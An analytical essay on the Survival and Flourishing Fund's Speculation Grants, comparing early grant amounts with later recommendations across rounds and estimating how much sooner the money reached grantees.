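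The totals for the first three rounds are the rounded amounts in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. When the table compares grants with recommendations for the second half of 2023, it counts only recommendations of Tallinn's money through SFF and its sister company.

Together, the six tables list 191 Speculation Grants worth $19.8 million. The excess is $3.96 million, about a fifth of that total, and more than half of it comes from the second half of 2023. One grant is probably listed twice, since the Oxford China Policy Lab has a Speculation Grant of exactly $13,645 in two rounds.

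The late-2023 round looks like an outlier. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), only one of 11 grants exceeds the recommendation. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, had $315,000 from Speculators and a recommendation of $116,000. The excess that spring was 9% of the money, about the same as in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) shows almost no excess. The improvement therefore looks dramatic if the comparison starts in late 2023, but hardly shows if it starts six months earlier.

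The first round's results also include some of Scott Aaronson's picks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for the first half of 2022 lists recommendations of $5,000 each for the Maine School of Science and Mathematics, AddisCoder and the MISE Foundation, compared with Speculation Grants of $30,000, $30,000 and $10,000 respectively. The caving society that received $20,000 also has a recommendation of $5,000. The Recommenders evidently didn't share Aaronson's enthusiasm for maths education, or at least didn't think it was a good use of this fund.

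Before 2024, most organisations in the tables had no Speculation Grant, so we can compare the Speculators' picks with the rest. In the first half of 2022, the median recommendation was $15,000 for organisations with a Speculation Grant and $244,000 for those without. In the next round it was $289,000 with a grant and $200,000 without, and in the first half of 2023 it was $460,000 with and $380,000 without. So after a poor start, the Speculators' picks did slightly better than other recommended organisations. This is weak evidence of good judgement, since larger organisations usually get larger recommendations and each round had only a few picks.

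### The overlap with Lightspeed Grants

In the second half of 2023, Tallinn was the largest Funder of both SFF's round and Lightspeed Grants. Lightspeed ran at the same time as SFF's round, with different Recommenders, and recommended $9.62 million. It settled its amounts first, and SFF used them as inputs to its own round to avoid giving too much to organisations that had applied to both (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

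A low recommendation from SFF's round can mean that the Recommenders disliked an organisation or that Lightspeed had already met much of its funding need. For example, Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group, had a Speculation Grant of $275,000 and a recommendation of $0 from SFF, but Lightspeed recommended $493,000.

Lightspeed paid in two instalments. For four organisations, SFF counted the Speculation Grant against the second instalment as well as against its own recommendation. This recovered about $451,000 of the excess:

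| Organisation | Speculation Grant | SFF recommendation | Lightspeed money offset | Remaining excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $885,000 | $48,000 | $297,818 | $539,182 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $600,000 | $397,875 | $22,125 | $180,000 |
| Orthogonal | $275,000 | $0 | $55,000 | $220,000 |
| Wytham Abbey | $275,000 | $0 | $76,000 | $199,000 |

The excess for the whole round falls from $2.18 million to $1.73 million. This matches SFF's own total of $2.51 million paid beyond the recommendations, after subtracting $777,000 that came from a separate $1 million grant Tallinn made to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

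The results are also harder to interpret because the Future of Life Institute, the round's other Funder, was to give some grantees much more than Tallinn was. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had a Speculation Grant of $577,000 and a recommendation of only $60,000 from Tallinn's money, but the institute was to give it another $769,000. The Oxford China Policy Lab was to get $1,000 from Tallinn and $252,000 from the institute.

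Only four of the 12 Speculation Grants were too large if we count everything that both processes recommended from any Funder: those to MATS, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Wytham Abbey and the Topos Institute. Together they were too large by about $0.98 million, or 27% of the Speculation Grant money. This figure is a better measure of how far the Speculators disagreed with the other evaluators, though the $1.73 million better measures how far the early grants raised total spending. Even by the $0.98 million measure, the round was the worst of the six.

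### Four contrasting grants

MATS trains people to do AI safety research. Its $885,000 in late 2023 is the largest excess in any of the tables, even after the Lightspeed offset. Lightspeed also recommended $282,300 for a separate London branch, so money available elsewhere may explain part of the difference. But the two sets of Recommenders together wanted to give the main program about $346,000, less than half of what it had already received.

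The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University received $480,000 before the 2024 round, but the round's recommendations for it totaled $32,000. Of that, $20,000 came from the simulated "mean" Recommender and $12,000 from the twelve real ones. This case accounts for more than half of the 2024 excess.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) uses the same curves to simulate the round with more money. An extra $5 million would have brought the lab nothing more, but an extra $10 million would have brought it $120,000 more. The lab was evidently somewhat below the level at which the money ran out, so its low recommendation doesn't mean that the Recommenders considered its work nearly worthless. Even with the extra $10 million, its total would have been $152,000, under a third of what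 Speculators gave it.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, is the best example of a large early grant that the Recommenders supported. It received $1,120,000 in Speculation Grants in 2024, more than any other organisation in any round. The Recommenders later recommended $1,621,000, more than two thirds of which speculators had already supplied.

The Speculators' 2024 result depends heavily on this one success. A year earlier, SFF and Lightspeed together recommended $420,000 for the same organisation. If the 2024 Recommenders had repeated that figure, the round's excess would have been $1.55 million instead of $0.85 million, or 32% of the money.

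SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous sequences, had a Speculation Grant of $80,000 in 2025 and a recommendation of $1.5 million. SFF had already recommended $803,000 for it in late 2023, so predicting that Recommenders might like it took no special insight. Given that history, and because the early grant was only about 5% of the recommended amount, SecureDNA was not clearly a better pick than the Action Fund.

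A Speculator can avoid excess by giving small amounts to organisations that past Recommenders have liked. The Action Fund's backers took a much larger risk, but its grant and SecureDNA's both add nothing to the excess. The results of the large grants are probably a better test of a Speculator's judgement.

### Whether the Speculators improved

The main change between late 2023 and 2024 was that Speculation Grants became much smaller. In late 2023 the median grant was $262,500, close to the average recommendation of about $269,000, so many grants were likely to exceed their recommendations unless Speculators were very good at predicting which organisations would get the most. In 2024 the median grant was only $20,000, while the average recommendation was slightly lower than before, at $238,000.

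Many Speculation Grants in 2024 did little more than get an application into the round. Twenty-one were for exactly $10,000. Even if the Recommenders had recommended only a dollar for each of those organisations, the excess would have grown by about $210,000. Only two of the 60 grants below $100,000 exceeded the recommended amount.

Larger grants allow a fairer comparison:

| Round | Grants of $100,000 or more | Above the recommendation |
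|---|---|---|
| Both 2022 rounds | 4 | 0 |
| 2023, first half | 9 | 1 |
| 2023, second half | 8 | 5 |
| 2024 | 11 | 5 |
| 2025 | 24 | 5 |

The share of large grants that exceeded the recommendation fell from 45% in 2024 to 21% in 2025. Speculators made more than twice as many large grants in 2025 without making more mistakes, at least by this measure.

But the 2025 round was also much bigger. SFF had estimated that it would recommend $10 million to $20 million, but it recommended $34.3 million, for only slightly more organisations than in 2024. The average recommendation rose by nearly two thirds, to $390,000, which left more room for early grants that would otherwise have been too large.

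By a rough calculation, if every recommendation in 2025 had been cut by the same proportion to bring the total down to 2024's $19.0 million, 19 of the 82 Speculation Grants would have exceeded the recommendation instead of seven. The excess would have been about $1.41 million, or 18% of the Speculation Grant money, the same share as in 2024. Among grants of $100,000 or more, 11 of 24 (46%) would have exceeded the recommendation, compared with 45% in 2024.

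In a real round with less money, the software would remove the least valuable dollars first instead of cutting every recommendation equally, so some organisations would lose everything and others almost nothing. Still, the calculation removes the whole improvement between 2024 and 2025, so the growth of the round could plausibly explain all of it. The tables offer little reason to think that Speculators became better judges that year.

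The same problem will affect any comparison with 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund originally estimated that its 2026 rounds would distribute $20 million to $40 million in total, but it now expects $63.64 million for the main set alone. Unless the Speculation Grants grew as quickly, the excess should be small even if Speculators chose no better than before.

### The grants that are missing

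The 2024 and 2025 tables omit organisations with no recommendation, so they leave out the Speculators' worst picks. For example, a $50,000 grant to a project that the Recommenders valued at zero should add $50,000 to the excess, but the tables don't include it.

The table for late 2023 lists Orthogonal and Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, only because SFF included Lightspeed's results. SFF itself recommended $0 for both. A table like the one for 2024 would omit them, and the round's excess before offsets would drop from $2.18 million to $1.63 million. Part of the apparent improvement after 2023 therefore comes from how SFF presents the results.

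The table is missing roughly 30 Speculation Grants from 2024, and probably more. Zvi Mowshowitz, a Recommender that year, writes that he had "well over 100 charities to evaluate", not counting those without a Speculation Grant, but the table lists 71.

If 30 missing organisations each received the minimum of $10,000 and the Recommenders gave them nothing, the excess for 2024 would rise from $0.85 million to about $1.15 million, or 22% of the money. If their grants averaged $68,000, like the listed ones, the excess would be about $2.9 million, or 42%. The lower figure is probably closer, because Speculators presumably gave less to organisations they felt less sure about, but nobody outside SFF can tell. Whatever the size of their grants, 30 more failures would put 37 of 101 grants above the recommendation, instead of 7 of 71.

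Aaronson's picks suggest that grants were often missing from the published results in the first year as well. Eight of his grants went through SFF, but only three of the recipients appear in either of the 2022 results tables. The missing recipients include Mathcamp, which got his largest grant. Silent Cry, which received the largest Speculation Grant of that year, isn't in either table.

An organisation missing from the published results hasn't necessarily failed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it lists "most" of its final recommendations and may add others later, and an organisation can withdraw or run into legal trouble with a grant. Some miss out narrowly. According to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), $580,000 of an extra $5 million would have gone to Manifold for Charity, the charity behind the funding platform Manifund,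 and $360,000 to an international association for safe and ethical AI. Neither appears in the main table of recipients.

SFF could settle most of this by also listing every Speculation Grant that the Recommenders valued at zero. If it doesn't want to embarrass the organisations, it could publish only the number and total value of these grants.

### Organisations without a Speculation Grant

The tables also show where Speculators may have overlooked good applications. In 2024, nine of the 80 organisations listed have no Speculation Grant beside them, and in 2025 six of the 88 entries have none. Recommendations for these entries totalled $2.02 million in 2024 and $1.38 million in 2025.

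The nine organisations in the 2024 cases got almost all of their money from the Fairness Track and none from the Main Track or the Freedom Track. The Fairness Track's three Recommenders directed $1.87 million of their $2.26 million to these organisations. The nine included university groups at Brown, Berkeley and Rhode Island, and the AI Objectives Institute, which had the largest recommendation at $538,000.

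Speculators may not have known or cared much about research on AI and fairness, in which case the nine groups are real misses from the Fairness Track's point of view. But the other nine Recommenders also directed nothing to these groups, so Speculators who shared the majority's views would have passed them over on purpose. The Fairness Recommenders may also have invited some of the groups themselves, perhaps too late for Speculators to read the applications properly.

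This pattern had disappeared by 2025. The Fairness Track directed only $5,000 to the six entries without a Speculation Grant, and most of their money came from the Freedom Track. Such entries' share of the round's money fell from 11% to 4%. Speculators may have learned what the Fairness Recommenders liked, or more of those applicants may have learned that they needed a Speculation Grant.

These counts are uncertain in both directions. According to SFF's notes, parentheses mark Speculation Grants to "certain" grantees, so a Speculator may have approved a grant even where the table has a blank. The tables also leave out good applications that neither a Speculator nor a Recommender brought into the round, and there could be many more of those.

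### What later Recommenders thought

A recommendation depends partly on who is on the panel and what else needs money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received a recommendation of $54,000 in 2024 and $1,607,000 in 2025. If a Speculator had given it $200,000 each year, the grant would have looked like a bad mistake in 2024 and a cautious success in 2025. ALLFED's recommendations fell from $1,159,000 in early 2023 to $113,000 in 2024 and $30,000 in 2025.

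Recommenders may also mark down an organisation they admire. In 2024 Mowshowitz thought METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, did great work, but he put less value on large grants to it because other donors could easily see its merits. He wanted to save his money for groups that would find it harder to raise funds elsewhere. A Speculator could have been right about METR's work and still lost budget on a large grant.

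Later rounds offer a second opinion. Of the seven organisations whose Speculation Grants exceeded the recommendation in late 2023, five had recommendations of more than $200,000 in 2024:

| Organisation | Speculation Grant, late 2023 | SFF recommendation from Tallinn's money, late 2023 | Recommendation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $885,000 | $48,000 | $639,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $600,000 | $397,875 | $1,621,000 |
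| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $577,000 | $60,000 | $1,083,000 |
| Topos Institute | $70,000 | $4,000 | $213,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $13,645 | $1,000 | $219,000 |

For these five, the Speculators' early confidence looks much more reasonable a year later. Perhaps the grants even helped the organisations develop in ways the next Recommenders liked. The 2024 round also had more money, and Lightspeed wasn't there to cover part of the need, so the larger recommendations don't prove that the first panel was wrong.

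The seven excess grants of 2024 have fared worse. Only three of the recipients appear in the 2025 table, and only the Effective Institutions Project received a recommendation larger than its earlier Speculation Grant ($378,000 against $210,000). The Australian lab isn't listed, though it may not have applied again.

Speculators and the round disagreed about the other two in both years. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $260,000 from Speculators in 2024, when the round recommended $53,000, and $235,000 in 2025, when it recommended $85,000. The Macrostrategy Research Initiative also received more from Speculators than the round recommended in both years, though the gap was much smaller. At least one Speculator evidently still believed in these organisations after the first panel had disagreed. Mathematical Metaphysics accounts for a quarter of the total excess of Speculator funding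 over recommendations across the two rounds.

The tables don't show what the institute achieves, so they can't be used to judge whether its backers were wrong. The later panels knew more than the earlier ones, but they too were mostly judging plans and reputations, often in a hurry. Mowshowitz read most of the 2024 applications only once. Speculators and Recommenders also come from overlapping circles, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes. To find out whether the picks did any good, someone would have to check after several years what a sample of organisations, including some that the Recommenders rejected, had done with the money.

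## Whether the grants shortened the wait for money

By SFF's timetable, an organisation that gets a Speculation Grant in spring can have the money about half a year before SFF pays the main round's grants. But most organisations get only a small part of their funding this way, and the rounds have become much slower since the program began. SFF doesn't publish when it received, approved or paid each request, so any estimate has to rely on the times SFF plans for or describes as typical.

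### The demand for emergency money

Speculation Grants predate the collapse of FTX, which made many organisations want them. Aaronson was inviting pitches in January 2022, ten months before the collapse. The exchange had funded the FTX Future Fund, a large source of grants for work on the long-term future, and the fund's whole team resigned on 11 November. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that they regretted the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" many were now in.

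Some grantees had counted on money that would never arrive, and others had money they didn't feel able to spend. On 16 November, Open Philanthropy, a large foundation working in the same fields, invited both groups to apply for funding. One category, quoted in a comment on *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, was for grantees who wanted to set funds aside for FTX's creditors and depositors. A small organisation that did this could lose months of reserves at once.

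Open Philanthropy also slowed its ordinary grants. It paused most new commitments in this area and expected to ask many applicants to wait about a month, though it continued to make some urgent grants. Smaller funders tried to help. The EA Forum (2022) index for that month lists an offer of emergency funding from Nonlinear, an organisation in the effective altruism movement, dated 13 November.

SFF's own forum post, *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, was up by 9 December, when a commenter elsewhere on the forum linked to it. SFF wrote that it had recently received "numerous emails" from organisations interested in expedited funding, but didn't mention FTX. *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets FTX grantees* is better evidence of a connection to FTX, since its title addresses FTX grantees. A commenter there quotes the explanation that Tallinn was doubling the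 budgets because of "recent extraordinary need". Many of the emails therefore probably came from organisations that FTX had left short of money, although SFF didn't say how many.

The larger budgets did little to help individuals who had lost FTX grants, because they needed a charity to host their work. But early funding for organisations grew, with the total of listed Speculation Grants more than tripling between the second round of 2022 and the first round of 2023.

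One reader of SFF's forum post asked when the next ordinary round would be, so that people short of funds could decide whether to wait for it. Nobody replied under the post. The question suggests demand for faster money, but it isn't quite a complaint that SFF was slow. A more direct criticism came in 2026 from the Recommender who thought the panel paid too little attention to how soon applicants would run out of money.

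### From a request to money in the bank

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says in its general FAQ that most Speculation Grant applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month. A charity then typically gets its money within about 20 business days, unless checks add another one to three months.

| Stage | Speculation Grant to a charity | Main round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Application to decision | One week at best, usually a few weeks to a month, with no fixed limit | 132 to 161 days from the deadline |
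| Decision to payment | About 20 business days, plus one to three months if checks take longer | Up to four months |
| Whole wait | About five weeks at best, two months if each stage takes a month, five months with long checks | Up to 253 days from the deadline |

SFF had similar targets in early 2023. According to its *Application Announcement* for that round, most organisations that asked for early money by 23 January would have a decision by 7 February. Most of the money would go out by 14 March, seven weeks after the request deadline.

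The usual time for a reply is weak evidence that Speculators read applications quickly, because SFF notifies unsuccessful applicants only after the last date for approvals. An organisation that applied on 22 April 2026 could expect to hear soon after 6 May, whatever the result. One that applied in early January and didn't get a grant might have waited four months to hear. If most organisations apply just before the deadline, most will hear within a month even if Speculators rarely read applications at other times.

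An organisation that applied in August 2026, after all four cut-offs, might hear nothing until the following May. Under SFF's rules, this wouldn't mean that anyone had forgotten the application, but the applicant couldn't tell from the silence whether any Speculator had read it.

Speculators seem to make many of their decisions in spring, since they approved more in April and May 2026 than SFF lists for the whole 2025 round. Those grants could still arrive months before the round's money, but they look more like an annual advance than emergency funding that works equally well all year.

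### The 2026 timetable

SFF counts the six to eight months of a round from when it announces the round to when it announces the recommendations. This includes the time organisations spend writing their applications, but not the wait for payment afterwards.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that its 2026 dates might change. If they hold, a charity could apply to the main round on the last day, 22 April, and have a Speculator approve a grant on 6 May. With the usual 20 business days for payment, the charity would receive that grant around 4 June. If the main round paid out on 31 December, the Speculation Grant would have arrived nearly seven months sooner.

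Slow checks could remove most of that advantage. If they added three months, the early money would arrive in early September. The charity might then get the rest in October, only a month later.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has published an expected total for its main 2026 round, so the Recommenders have evidently finished their work. But SFF groups its announcements by year without dating them, so its list doesn't show whether applicants heard back in September as planned. As of early December, SFF had until the end of the month to meet its payment target for the main round, and until the end of March 2027 for the theme rounds.

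Matching pledges can take even longer. AI Safety Camp, which helps people begin careers in AI safety, was still trying to unlock up to $50,000 of SFF matching money before a 31 March 2026 deadline.

### How the ordinary wait grew

A Speculation Grant had a much smaller head start in 2022. Applications for that year's second round closed on 30 August, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute the money by the end of November. That is three months from deadline to payment, compared with more than eight in 2026.

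If early money took seven weeks to arrive in both years, it would have come about six weeks before money from the round in 2022 and more than six months before it in 2026. The gap is over four times as long in 2026, but only because the round has slowed down. An organisation that received all its money from the round would have waited five months longer in 2026 than in 2022.

Some of the slowdown probably comes from the growth of the rounds since late 2022, when SFF expected to distribute only about $8 million. Speculation Grants may also have made a slow round easier to accept, since applicants with urgent needs had another option.

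The change from two main rounds a year to one lengthened the wait for organisations that just miss a deadline. An organisation that was a day late on 31 August 2022 could enter the next round by 30 January 2023. If that round also took three months to pay, the money would arrive about eight months after the missed deadline. An organisation that was a day late in April 2026 might wait 20 months, until the end of December 2027, if the next round follows the same calendar.

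Most organisations don't miss a deadline by a day. If needs arise evenly through the year, an organisation waits on average for half the time between deadlines, which is three months with two rounds a year and six months with one. Adding the planned time from deadline to payment gives:

2022: 3 + 3 = 6 months

2026: 6 + 8 = 14 months

An organisation that can plan its year around SFF's calendar will wait less than this average. But Speculation Grants were meant for needs that an organisation couldn't plan for. SFF still describes the alternative as a wait of "a few months", but many applicants now wait much longer.

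SFF did remove one obstacle: in early 2023 late applications were ineligible for Speculation Grants, and they no longer are.

### How much of the money came early

In both rounds of 2022, Speculators had already supplied about 7% of the money that the round recommended. The share was 9% in early 2023 and 21% in both 2024 and 2025. (These figures leave out any part of a Speculation Grant that was larger than the recommendation. They also skip late 2023, when the overlap with Lightspeed Grants complicates the comparison.)

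The growth from 7% to 21% is substantial, but about four fifths of the recommended money still arrives at the round's pace. If the early fifth comes six months sooner, the average recommended dollar arrives

0.21 × 6 ≈ 1.3 months sooner.

The planned wait for money from the round itself grew by about five months between late 2022 and 2026. If Speculation Grants kept their 2025 share of the money, they would offset only about a quarter of that increase. Even with a fifth of the money arriving after two months, the average dollar would arrive about 6.7 months after the deadline. In late 2022, SFF planned to pay all grantees within three months, including those with no Speculation Grant.

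However, an average weights every dollar equally, and the first few months of salaries matter most to a group that is about to close. A better test is how long the early money could keep an organisation going. If the round's recommendation of $500,000 would pay for exactly one year of work, an earlier Speculation Grant of $20,000 would cover about 15 days.

The same calculation for some organisations in the 2024 results and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's results for 2025 gives very different answers:

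| Organisation | Speculation Grant | Round's recommendation | Time the early money would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society, 2025 | $10,000 | $336,000 | 11 days |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | $95,000 | $2,035,000 | 17 days |
| SecureDNA, 2025 | $80,000 | $1,500,000 | 19 days |
| Palisade Research, 2024 | $230,000 | $586,000 | 4.7 months |
| AI & Democracy Foundation, 2025 | $110,000 | $195,000 | 6.8 months |
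| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, 2024 | $1,120,000 | $1,621,000 | 8.3 months |

If the round's money came seven months after the Speculation Grant, the grant could have covered the Action Fund's costs for the whole gap and the AI & Democracy Foundation's for nearly all of it. The first three organisations would have needed almost all their money for those months from somewhere else.

They may well have had it, since organisations have reserves and other donors, and a recommendation isn't a yearly budget. The smallest grants may only have been a way into the round. Still, the table suggests that counting the organisations that received something early would exaggerate the program's effect on the wait. Even the median Speculation Grant of 2025, at $40,000, wouldn't pay a small research team for long.

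### What grantees' experiences add

Aaronson's Speculation Grants are among the better-documented quick decisions. He took 15 days to choose the charities, and at least one had its money in time for that summer. The whole wait was longer than 15 days, because each charity still had to apply to SFF and pass its checks.

PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI, received several Speculation Grants in 2024 but nothing from the main round. Its director, Holly Elmore, wrote that she had not expected this. The group hadn't needed to do much fundraising before. When it appealed to other donors that November, it had only enough money to last until the end of the year and was seeking $150,000 to operate until the middle of 2025.

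The early grants evidently helped PauseAI US pay its staff while it waited. They may also have made it too confident about the round, and so delayed its search for money elsewhere. The slow decision was also a problem because an earlier rejection would have left more time to find other donors. One reader responded by giving $90,000, or 60% of the target.

Two cases can't represent the more than 190 Speculation Grants in SFF's results, let alone the requests that failed. An organisation that closed while waiting for a reply would have little reason to write publicly about SFF's processing times, so published accounts probably overrepresent organisations that survived.

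### Other attempts to pay faster

Before SFF created its Speculators, the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the grantmaking group EA Funds, had tried to reduce delays. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues write in *July 2021*, a report on 18 of the fund's grants, that it had replaced its rounds with rolling applications. They also report that the fund received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, so he was already supporting a fund without fixed deadlines.

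Two of the 18 grants show how a gap in funding can affect one person. The fund gave the writer Thomas Moynihan $27,819 for six months of work on a book while he waited for a grant from another funder. It gave JJ Hepburn, who advised people trying to enter AI safety research, $25,000 for six months because he would otherwise probably have needed to take a different job.

Rolling applications remove the wait for a deadline, but the fund's staff still have to read and decide on each application. Bergal and colleagues don't give decision times for these grants, so we can't tell how much time the change saved.

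Lightspeed Grants tried to speed up group evaluation itself. In 2023 it aimed to decide within 60 days, using about five evaluators and a process modelled on SFF's. This suggests that SFF could avoid much of the delay in its rounds and still have several people compare applications. But Lightspeed had a smaller panel than SFF has now, and it appears in SFF's list of announcements only in 2023.

Speculators were still faster for some organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund notes that Speculation Grants it had "already distributed" covered part of what Lightspeed recommended. There is little other evidence about the order in which grantees received money.

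Manifund uses individual grantmakers called regrantors, who resemble Speculators but work on a public platform. *Regranting in 2026* describes how three of them gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, between August and December 2023. Apollo had launched only that May, but it had received $2 million from two larger funders, Open Philanthropy and SFF, before the regrantors' money came.

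Astralis Foundation runs a newer program, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, and promises applicants a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight. The call for proposals closes on 23 October 2026. The foundation expects to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Applicants with a project in mind should need less than an hour for the first form, whereas SFF requires a full application even for a $10,000 Speculation Grant.

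If Astralis keeps its promise, it will decide on large grants about as quickly as SFF normally pays small ones. Its task is easier because its proposals are all on one subject, while SFF's main panel had more than 200 applications on many subjects. At the start of December it was too early to judge whether Astralis had met its deadline, because the last applicants weren't due a final answer until the 18th.

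### The dates that would settle the question

SFF could replace most of these estimates by publishing the dates when each applicant submitted a request, when SFF reported the decision and when the money arrived. Every application already has an ID, and whoever makes the payments must keep records of them, so SFF could probably obtain the dates with little extra work. It could remove the organisations' names and publish only the typical wait and the wait for the slowest tenth.

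Those figures would be most useful if SFF reported them separately for spring and the rest of the year, and for grants below and above $100,000. SFF would also need to include refusals and requests still waiting after one, three and six months. Otherwise a program would look fast even if it answered ten strong applicants in a week and ignored a hundred others.

Even with complete dates, SFF could tell whether the money came soon enough only by comparing each wait with how long the applicant's existing funds would have lasted. SFF's older form required applicants to give their available funds and budget, which would be enough for a rough estimate. For example, a charity with $60,000 left and costs of $20,000 a month can survive a two-month wait for a Speculation Grant, but not another three months of checks on the payment.
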